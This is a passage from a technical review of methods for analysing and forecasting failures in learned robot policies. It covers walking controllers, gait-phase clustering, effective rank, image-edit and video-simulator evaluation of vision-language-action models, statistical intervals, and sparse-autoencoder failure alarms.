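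Experiments on monkeys that turned a pedal by hand had shown a similar contrast between the motor cortex and the muscles. But the activity of the monkeys' motor cortex rotated the same way for forward and backward pedalling, whereas the activity of the robot's network rotated in opposite directions for forward and backward walking. Opposite rotations could increase tangling, but it stayed low because the loops for the two walking directions were far apart.

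The researchers report nearly identical structure in other controllers that they trained independently, so the finding does not depend on one set of random starting weights. But it is a correlation, and they did not compare tangling with how often controllers fell. They also trained with a limit of 4 steps, the same limit used for the fragile controller in the other study. Low tangling may therefore be common to all controllers that can walk, in which case it would be of little help in predicting which of them will fall. In their one related experiment, they gave a single simulated robot a sudden push, and the memory returned to its loop within one or two gait cycles.

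Giving the network its own previous action as an additional input had a clearer effect, increasing tangling. Many walking controllers have this input, including the ANYmal policy that Rudin and colleagues trained, so an analyst should not compare tangling between controllers with different inputs.

### Phases of a stride

People describe a gait in phases, such as stance, when a foot supports the body, and swing, when the foot moves forward. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, tried to recover phases automatically for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional runner with one front leg and one back leg. They recorded 5,000 steps from one trained policy. One algorithm mapped the robot's states onto a plane, placing similar states close together, and another grouped them into clusters.

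To choose the number of clusters, they minimised the uncertainty about which cluster comes next:

$$H_c = -\sum_i p_i \sum_j p_{ij} \log p_{ij},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of steps in cluster $i$ and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$ at the next step. This gave ten clusters. Cluster 7 led to cluster 8 in 250 of 251 cases, an uncertainty of about 0.04 bits. Cluster 5, in which the robot leaves the ground, led to cluster 0 in 276 cases and to cluster 6 in 244, an uncertainty of about 1.25 bits.

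The runner therefore had two strides. In the shorter one, it went from cluster 5 straight back to the start of the cycle. In the longer one, it leaned further back in the air, landed on its rear leg or both legs, and jumped again. Yasui and colleagues fitted simple models to the policy's actions before each kind of stride, and found that the body's pitching speed influenced those actions more before the longer stride. They conclude that the policy switches between strides according to this speed.

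Such a map can reveal an irregular stride that doesn't show up in an average reward. But the clusters come from the robot's posture and motion, not from activity inside its network, so they are weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that the policy "internally" represents phases. A runner controlled by a fixed, hand-written rhythm would also produce clusters in a regular order. The explanation of the branch also rests on a correlation. An analyst could test it by rewinding the simulation to cluster 5, changing only the pitching speed, and counting how often each stride follows.

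In a follow-up, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026), in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, added the policy's actions and the following step to the data, and applied the method to the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2D as well. They scored each set of phases by

$$C_{\text{ext}} = \sum_i w_i\,(1 - P_{ii})\,\max_{j \neq i} P_{ij},$$

where $w_i$ is the share of steps in phase $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from phase $i$ to phase $j$. The average scores over ten random seeds were 0.85 for HalfCheetah, 0.46 for Ant and 0.02 for Walker2D.

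Walker2D's score does not show that its gait is almost random, because the score falls whenever a phase lasts more than one step. If every phase lasted about 6.6 steps and always led to the same next phase, the gait would be perfectly regular, but $P_{ii}$ would be about 0.85 and the largest other probability about 0.15, giving a score of 0.02. The images of Walker2D's phases are more informative than the score. They show that it drags one leg like a rod and pushes itself along with the other, a fault that anyone watching the robot could see.

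### Effective rank and smooth motion

Phases can also help researchers measure the network itself. In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) studied memoryless controllers for Spot and calculated how each of 12 actions responds to a small change in each of 48 inputs. These responses also form a Jacobian, but it relates inputs to actions rather than one hidden state to the next.

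A matrix has singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, which measure how strongly its output responds in a set of independent directions. Dividing each by their total gives shares $p_i$, and the effective rank is

$$\text{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

If all 12 singular values are equal, the effective rank is 12. If only two are nonzero, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 1.4 because one direction accounts for most of the response.

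Tommaselli and colleagues compared the plain stack of layers common in walking controllers with SimBa, a design that rescales signals as they pass through the network and adds each block's output to its input. They trained 15 controllers of each kind and calculated the effective rank separately for swing states, with at most one foot on the ground, and stance states, with at least three.

Across all states, the average effective rank was nearly the same, at 9.77 for SimBa and 9.85 for the plain networks. But SimBa's rank was on average 1.36 higher in swing than in stance, compared with 0.11 higher for the plain networks, and every SimBa controller had a larger difference than every plain one. This result comes from thirty controllers, so it is far better supported than the comparison of two sets of fixed points. It still depends on how the inputs are scaled. In raw units, the average difference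 between swing and stance was 0.30 for SimBa and −0.08 for the plain networks, and the two designs no longer differed significantly. The comparison also leaves out states with two feet down, where a trotting robot can spend most of its time. One SimBa controller spent 97 per cent of its run in those states.

The researchers also ran ten controllers, five of each design, on a physical Spot. They measured jitter, which can make the motors vibrate, as the share of the energy in the joints' motion at frequencies above 10 hertz. SimBa controllers had less jitter on average both in simulation and on hardware, but the difference on hardware was not statistically significant. In simulation, the plain networks had 2.23 times as much jitter as SimBa, or 1.43 times as much without the smallest of them.

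Across the ten controllers in simulation, those with a higher overall rank tended to have less jitter (correlation −0.65). Within each design, however, the correlation was −0.10 for the plain networks and +0.40 for SimBa, so most of the association comes from the difference between designs, which could affect rank and jitter separately. The researchers measured the gap between swing and stance on different controllers from those they ran on the robot, so they could not test whether the gap predicts how smoothly a particular controller moves. They did not use it to predict falls either.

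Tommaselli and colleagues changed the training by reusing each batch of data ten times instead of five, which is known to damage PPO policies. In the largest plain network, the gap between swing and stance rose from 0.03 to 1.24, close to SimBa's, while its reward for a well-timed trot fell from 8.45 to 7.35. A developer who assumed that a large gap meant a good controller would therefore have chosen the overtrained network. They recommend recording the rank in each phase alongside reward, tracking error and smoothness, and inspecting the policy more closely if the rank changes without explanation.

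## Forecasting and explaining failures of general manipulation policies

Spot's controllers receive 48 numbers, so researchers could calculate how each action responds to each input. This is much harder for a policy that works from camera images. A single colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and moving one object changes thousands of them. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe a policy that puts alphabet soup into a basket on command. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the policy put the soup on the floor.

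Many camera-driven policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which also take a written instruction. Developers want VLAs to handle rooms and objects they have not been tested with. Developers cannot try every combination of room and object on a physical robot, so they need to forecast which combinations will cause failures.

### Policies trained on demonstrations

A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. Developers then train it to imitate the actions in recorded robot demonstrations (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*). Most often, they reassign a few rarely used tokens, the units of text that the model outputs, to represent robot movements. Other VLAs have a second network, called an action expert, which produces a short sequence of movements at once.

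Imitation learning has no reward for the policy to exploit, but it can fail in other ways. Demonstrations mostly show the task going well, so a small error can take the arm to a position that no demonstration covered. The next action may then be worse, and the errors build up in the closed loop. A policy can also match the demonstrations without learning to locate objects visually. If a basket was always in the same place, repeating one fixed motion works as well in training as finding the basket.

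The policies in the three main studies below learned largely by imitation. Some developers also fine-tune VLAs with reinforcement learning, but none of the three studies reports testing such a policy. Analysts could apply the same methods to one, since the methods need only the policy's inputs, outputs and internal activity. But they would have to measure the methods' accuracy again, because a policy that has also learned by trial and error may fail in different situations.

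### Forecasts from edited photographs

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboART, a method for forecasting which changes to a scene would make a policy fail, without running the robot in the changed scene. RoboART starts with photographs from the robot's cameras at the beginning of ordinary episodes. An image-editing model changes one factor in each photograph, following a written instruction such as "add a person close to the table". It makes four versions, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects them all.

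The researchers then feed the edited image to the policy and record its embedding, a vector of activations that the policy computes before it chooses an action. If $\phi(o)$ is the embedding of image $o$, and the images $o_i$ come from ordinary episodes, the anomaly score is

$$s(o) = \min_i \left(1 - \frac{\phi(o) \cdot \phi(o_i)}{\|\phi(o)\|\,\|\phi(o_i)\|}\right).$$

The score is 0 if the embedding points in the same direction as that of some ordinary image, and 1 if it is at right angles to the closest one. In the experiments, the researchers averaged over the five or ten nearest images. Because the embedding comes from the policy itself, a change that the policy ignores should hardly affect the score, even if the change covers much of the image.

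An image counts as anomalous if its score is above a threshold $\tau$. The researchers choose $\tau$ so that the share of anomalies among ordinary images matches the policy's ordinary failure rate. If the policy normally succeeds 65 per cent of the time, about 35 per cent of ordinary images must score above $\tau$. For a changed factor $f$, the forecast success rate is then

$$\hat{R}_f = 1 - \alpha_f,$$

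where $\alpha_f$ is the share of edited images above the same threshold. If 90 of 100 edited images are anomalous, the forecast is 10 per cent.

The choice of threshold makes this rule correct on average in ordinary conditions, but it may not work in others. An unusual image may not lead to a failure, and the 35 per cent of ordinary images counted as anomalous may not be the ones where the robot fails, so the rule is a guess that only physical trials could test.

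### Twelve conditions on a real arm

Majumdar and colleagues tested it on two diffusion policies that pick up objects from a table. Diffusion policies produce a motion by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in steps. One policy was a standard design, and the other also used a conventional motion planner for large movements. A planning program supplied more than 3,000 training demonstrations. Each policy succeeded in about 65 per cent of 30 ordinary trials.

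The researchers then ran each policy at least 20 times in each of twelve changed conditions, more than 500 trials in total. The conditions were three colours of light, three colours of table background, four distracting objects, a person standing near the table, and a table of a different height.

Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the success rate of the policy with the planner from about 65 per cent to about 10 per cent, while a person near the table made little difference. RoboART correctly forecast that the change in height would do far more harm. A tester could easily have expected the opposite, because the demonstrations included objects in many positions on the table.

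The table below gives the average gap between forecast and measured success rates, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also gives the rank correlation, which is 1 when the forecasts rank all twelve conditions correctly. The researchers repeated the analysis with real photographs of the changed scenes to separate errors in the image editing from errors in the anomaly score.

| | Policy with planner | Standard policy |
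|---|---|---|
| Average error, edited images | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error, real photographs | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Rank correlation, real photographs | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Majumdar and colleagues describe the forecast errors with edited images as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. That description fits the policy with the planner but understates the errors for the standard policy. Even if every forecast were exactly right, chance would make the measured rates differ from the forecasts by up to about 0.09 on average. The average error is 0.10 for the policy with the planner, barely above that level, but 0.19 for the standard policy, about twice that level.

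Forecasts from real photographs were no more accurate than forecasts from edited ones, so poor image editing was probably not the main source of error. The comparison is rough because the researchers had only about 20 real photographs per condition and 100 edited ones.

Forecasts with an average error of 0.1 to 0.2 are too imprecise to show whether a policy meets a requirement such as 92 per cent success, but they can help in choosing what to test or train next. The researchers collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts for the policy with the planner: blue light, a blue table background and the changed table height. After further training on a mixture of old and new data, success rose to between two and seven times its earlier level in those conditions, and to between two and five times under the other lights and backgrounds. Training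 on the same amount of new data from randomly chosen conditions would show how much of this gain came from using the forecasts.

RoboART can only detect changes that show up in an image. A heavier object that looks the same will produce the same score, even if the robot cannot lift it. The edits leave shadows unchanged when the lighting changes, and they treat each camera separately, so an added object may have a different shape in each view. The method uses only the first image of an episode, before the policy acts.

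### Running a policy inside generated video

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) used generated video to follow the policy's actions as well. Their team at Google DeepMind further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on recordings of robots. The resulting model takes the current images from four cameras and a sequence of robot poses, and generates the images those poses should lead to.

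The policy and the video model run in a closed loop. The policy takes in the images and outputs a second of motion, the video model generates the images the cameras would record, and the policy uses those to output its next motion. Each episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded.

The researchers tested eight versions of a VLA trained on human demonstrations with two-armed robots. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and ran the same combinations on real robots. Some instructions contained typos, and some were in Spanish. For scenes unlike those in training, an image-editing model added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. The researchers then built matching scenes by hand. In total, they ran more than 1,600 physical trials.

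They measured errors in ranking as well as correlation. If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, the ranking error is

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j\ |R_i - R_j|\, v_{ij},$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose that three policies really succeed 80, 50 and 45 per cent of the time, and the simulator swaps the last two. The largest mistake involving either of them is 0.05, so the ranking error is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03. Swapping two nearly equal policies costs little, which suits a developer who only wants to avoid choosing a much worse one.

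The video model ranked the eight versions accurately in familiar scenes. For the best version, it correctly predicted that soft toys would reduce the success rate least, coloured cloths more, and unfamiliar objects most. Across these kinds of change, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86 and the ranking error, calculated in the same way, was 0.06. However, the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. The video model simulated contact between the gripper and small objects poorly, and in one clip an object appeared from nowhere.

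The videos can also show a developer how the policy fails, which a forecast rate does not. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana instead. The researchers found that many failures with unfamiliar objects happened this way. More demonstrations of accurate grasping would probably not fix these failures, because the policy is choosing the wrong object.

### Unsafe behaviour found in video

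Some tests are too dangerous to run on a physical robot, which is one reason safety cases for general-purpose robots rely on offline evaluation. Choromanski and colleagues used a language model to propose hazardous scenes and keep only those where the danger depended on both the picture and the instruction. They left out obviously unsafe requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a separate filter could reject those without running the policy.

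In one generated scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and a person's hand was close to the block. The robot reached for the block and its gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it, which could have broken the screen. When the researchers recreated both scenes with real props, the physical robot behaved the same way.

These results are useful because a developer can fix a policy that would make the robot touch someone's hand without first putting a person at risk. But the researchers do not report how many of the hazards predicted in video they tried to reproduce, so the two cases do not show how often such predictions are wrong. They also do not show how many real hazards did not appear in the video, which matters more for safety. A video model that handles contact poorly could show a gripper passing just beside a finger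 that the real gripper would touch.

### From a good ranking to a failure rate

A newer system, *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026), agrees even more closely with real trials. The researchers trained a video model on a large public collection of robot recordings. They then ran eight policies in generated video, starting from the opening images of episodes in RoboArena, a set of real-world tests on the same type of robot. This produced 4,186 episodes of 30 seconds each. The average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real RoboArena results.

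The main technical difficulty was keeping the video accurate for 30 seconds. Like the learned simulator that Singh studied, a video model continues from its own predictions, so small errors build up. Jeon and colleagues therefore trained the model partly on its own slightly wrong frames, and mixed in real frames so that the video would still follow the robot's actions. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes another design, which stays stable for more than ten minutes on a single consumer graphics card, and reports a strong correlation between simulated and real performance.

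A correlation near 1 is good evidence that a simulator can rank policies, but it does not establish how often any of them fails. Suppose three policies succeed 90, 80 and 60 per cent of the time in reality, and 99, 98 and 96 per cent of the time in a simulator. The simulated rates are a straight-line function of the real ones, so the correlation is exactly 1 and the ranking is correct. But the best policy fails ten times as often as its simulated rate implies.

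RoboWorld's scores measure progress, so they are not success rates either. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, gives each episode between 0 and 5 points. Jeon and colleagues chose this because pass-or-fail scoring would count it as the policy's failure when an object vanished from the video halfway through. Progress scores are sensible for comparing policies, but a policy that always completed most of the task and never finished it would still score well.

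### A valid interval from real and simulated trials

Badithela and colleagues' estimator corrects a simulator's average score using a small number of paired physical trials, so the correction is uncertain too. To make a claim about real performance, the developer needs an interval that contains the true average with a stated probability.

Let $Y$ be a policy's real score in a randomly chosen scene and $f$ its simulated score in the same scene. The true average is

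$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[f] + \mathbb{E}[Y - f].$$

Suppose the simulations give an interval that contains $\mathbb{E}[f]$ with probability at least 99 per cent, and the paired trials give one that contains $\mathbb{E}[Y - f]$ with probability at least 91 per cent. The probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most 1 + 9 = 10 per cent. Adding the two lower ends together and the two upper ends together therefore gives an interval that contains $\mu$ with probability at least 90 per cent. If the simulated average is between 0.70 and 0.76 and the average difference is between −0.12 and 0.02, the real average is between 0.58 and 0.78.

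This method works however inaccurate the simulator is, because the paired trials measure its average error. An inaccurate simulator only makes the interval wider. The scenes must still be sampled randomly from the conditions of interest, and the scores must have known limits. Badithela and colleagues show that the interval is then valid for any number of trials, not only very large ones. They also developed a version that analyses all the data together and usually gives a narrower interval than adding two separate intervals.

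Whether the simulations narrow the interval depends on how much the difference $Y - f$ varies from scene to scene. If the real and simulated scores both have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, then

$$\text{Var}(Y - f) = 2\sigma^2(1 - \rho).$$

This variance is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. The first policy that Badithela and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.72, which reduces the variance to $0.56\sigma^2$. Their second policy had a correlation of −0.05, which raises it to $2.1\sigma^2$, so the developer would do better to ignore the simulator. When they added a harder starting position for the second policy, the correlation rose to 0.59 and the simulations replaced about a fifth of the physical trials.

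This correlation is across scenes for one policy, whereas the 0.989 reported for RoboWorld is across the average scores of eight policies, so the RoboWorld figure doesn't show whether the method would work well there. A simulator could predict every policy's average correctly but still mispredict which scenes each one fails in. Badithela and colleagues suggest measuring the correlation across scenes for video models. Choromanski and colleagues ran the same 80 combinations in video and on real robots, so they have the kind of data needed to measure it.

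Badithela and colleagues improved the match between paired trials by using the same random seed in both and averaging over 20 simulated starts from a 2-centimetre square around each real starting position. When they ran up to 50,000 simulations, the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 physical trials.

They warn against choosing a method only because its intervals are narrow. In a test where they could calculate the true average, the intervals from another way of combining the two kinds of trial appeared to miss it more often as they added simulations. For a release decision, an interval that is too narrow is worse than a wide one because it overstates how much the developer has learned from the trials.

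### Separating a policy's activations into features

A forecast of how often a policy will fail does not explain why it fails. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a method that searches the activations of VLAs for explanations of their failures.

A single number in a VLA's activations rarely has a clear meaning, because the network represents more things than it has numbers to represent them with. Each number therefore takes part in representing many things at once. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features,

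$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $\alpha_i$ is its strength (zero for most features), and $b$ is a constant vector. Training makes the following quantity small:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i.$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many or strong features. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and $b$ is zero. Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct it perfectly with strengths of 3 and 4, a total of 7. One feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs it perfectly with a strength of 5. If (3, 4) and its multiples are common because they represent something the policy often uses, such as a closed gripper, training favours giving them their own feature.

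For OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion parameters, each activation vector at the chosen layer has 4,096 numbers, and the autoencoder has 16,384 features. On one set of tasks, about 50 features were active at a time. They left about a fifth of the variation in the activations unexplained, so the features may miss some of what the policy represents.

### Names that have to pass a test

People usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, which makes it easy to see a pattern that isn't there. Ahmed and colleagues instead fixed a list of concepts before looking at any feature. Some describe the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others the policy's next action, such as "gripper closing next". In simulation, the simulator determines when each concept is true.

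A feature is named after a concept only if the feature is active at least 50 times and the concept is true on at least 90 per cent of those occasions. The feature must also be active on at least 5 per cent of the occasions when the concept is true. If several concepts qualify, the feature is named after the one for which this second percentage is highest. The name must then pass the same test on new episodes.

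For example, if a feature is active 200 times and the gripper is about to close in 190 of those cases, the feature meets the first requirement with 95 per cent. If the gripper is about to close 1,000 times in all, the feature covers 19 per cent of those cases and meets the second requirement.

For OpenVLA, the new episodes included a task that the researchers had not used to train the autoencoder or choose names. The features' names still applied on this task, but single neurons and random directions did not qualify for names. Features from an untrained copy of OpenVLA did not qualify either, so the names depend on what the policy learned.

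### Forcing a feature on

A feature can track a concept without affecting the robot, and so can the information that a probe reads from a hidden state. Ahmed and colleagues therefore clamped features, holding a feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength while the simulated robot ran. In OpenVLA, they tested 14 concepts that describe which way the robot moves. For 12 of these, clamping a single feature raised the share of steps in which the robot moved that way from 0–25 per cent to 92–100 per cent. Clamping other features or random directions raised it by no more than 8 percentage points.

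Häon and colleagues had earlier changed a robot's motion without an autoencoder, by overriding the activations of groups of neurons in OpenVLA that were associated with words such as "fast" and "slow". The simulated arm moved about 28 per cent further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones. Clamping a single feature to change direction had a much clearer effect.

In another VLA, π0.5, clamping had the opposite effect. Clamping the feature named for movement in the positive x direction reduced the share of steps with that movement from 36 to 6 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the name is still correct, because the feature is active when that movement comes next, and attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions. An engineer who used the name to steer the robot would still have sent it the wrong way. Clamping also forces a feature beyond its normal range,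 so it shows that the feature can influence the robot but not how much it does in ordinary use.

### Memorised or general features

A feature that is active in only a few training episodes may reflect a memorised scene, and a policy that relies on such features could fail when the scene changes. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues concluded that a large majority of the features they found were memorised (*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, 2026). According to Ahmed and colleagues, Swann's team classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA. Swann and colleagues add on the project's web page that fine-tuning on small datasets increases memorisation and that larger datasets encourage general features.

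Ahmed and colleagues argue that this conclusion depends on the method. Swann and colleagues averaged all the activations from one camera frame before training their autoencoder, which can blur features that belong to one part of the image or one word. They also named features by inspection. MIND trains on each activation vector separately and tests every name on new episodes, and it found general features for dozens of concepts.

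The two results can both be true. Swann and colleagues asked what share of all features is general, while Ahmed and colleagues asked whether general features exist for particular concepts. An autoencoder with thousands of features can have general ones for those concepts even if nearly all the rest are memorised. When Ahmed and colleagues analysed π0.5 on a real robot that put a pot on a stove, at most 150 of the 8,192 features in its vision-language network (under 2 per cent) kept their concept label on new attempts. The others are not necessarily memorised, since a general feature would also go unlabelled if its concept was not on the list.

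Researchers could settle this by applying Swann and colleagues' classification to the autoencoders from MIND. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes a similar method for use across different models. Its classifier is trained on features that people have checked, and takes as inputs four of Swann and colleagues' measurements, including how many episodes a feature appears in and how long it stays active.

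Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them while the policy was receiving images of the scene for another. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, the policy reproduced the motion for the recorded task. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because a policy that had learned to locate objects would probably do the same, since the inserted activations would contain the old locations. The soup on the floor is better evidence. A developer can easily repeat that test by moving the target a few centimetres and checking whether the arm's path moves with it.

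### An alarm made from named features

MIND also uses its named features to detect failures while the robot is working. At each step, it records whether each feature is active, how often it was active over three recent periods, and how often it has switched on and off. A weighted sum of these values gives a failure score, and MIND raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three steps in a row.

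The researchers compared this with an alarm based on the raw activations. They measured accuracy by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, and is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Policy and task | Raw activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three sets of simulated tasks | 1.00, 0.91, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.89, 0.92 |
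| LingBot-VLA, lifting a simulated pot | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a simulated bell | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid on a stove | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

For π0.5 in simulation, the difference between 0.991 and 0.988 is well within the margin of error. But the named features gave false alarms in 3 per cent of successful episodes instead of 6, and typically detected a failure 10 steps after it began instead of 25. On the real robot, neither alarm was clearly better than guessing. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the short recordings, since an operator stopped the robot about two seconds after something went wrong.

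Since the two alarms are about equally accurate, the main reason to prefer named features is that they might explain the failure. Suppose a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active and the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not, MIND attributes the failure to a decision to close too early. A language model then turns this into a short note.

So far, these notes often misidentify the failure. They gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA and in 3 of 8 on the real robot's stove task. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the list of concepts. Another likely problem is that MIND treats an inactive feature as evidence that the policy did not represent the concept, although a feature can be named after a concept even if it is inactive in up to 95 per cent of the cases where that concept is true. On the real robot, a linear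 probe could read every concept on the list from the policy's activations, including those without a named feature.

### Using the features before release

An alarm that needs a running robot cannot forecast failures in conditions that nobody has tried, but it can help a developer learn more from tests they have to run anyway. Successful test runs with high failure scores may have come close to failing, so the developer could watch those first and repeat them with small changes. Clamping a feature could also show whether a policy update has changed how that feature affects the arm.

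More ambitiously, researchers could predict a policy's weaknesses from the features themselves. If the features that control a grasp are active only in episodes with one table height, the policy may fail at other heights. To test this approach, researchers could record predictions for a set of new conditions, run the robot in all of them, and compare the results with both these predictions and RoboART's forecasts. Ahmed and colleagues did not attempt this.

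A developer who plans to ship the alarm with the robot also has to test the alarm before release. With a false alarm rate of 3 per cent, a robot that completes 500 tasks a day would stop unnecessarily about 15 times a day. The alarm may also miss kinds of failure that were rare or hard to see in the data used to build it. In the cup-stacking task, the best version caught every attempt that failed on the second cup but none that failed on the first, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state that the alarm had learned to recognise.
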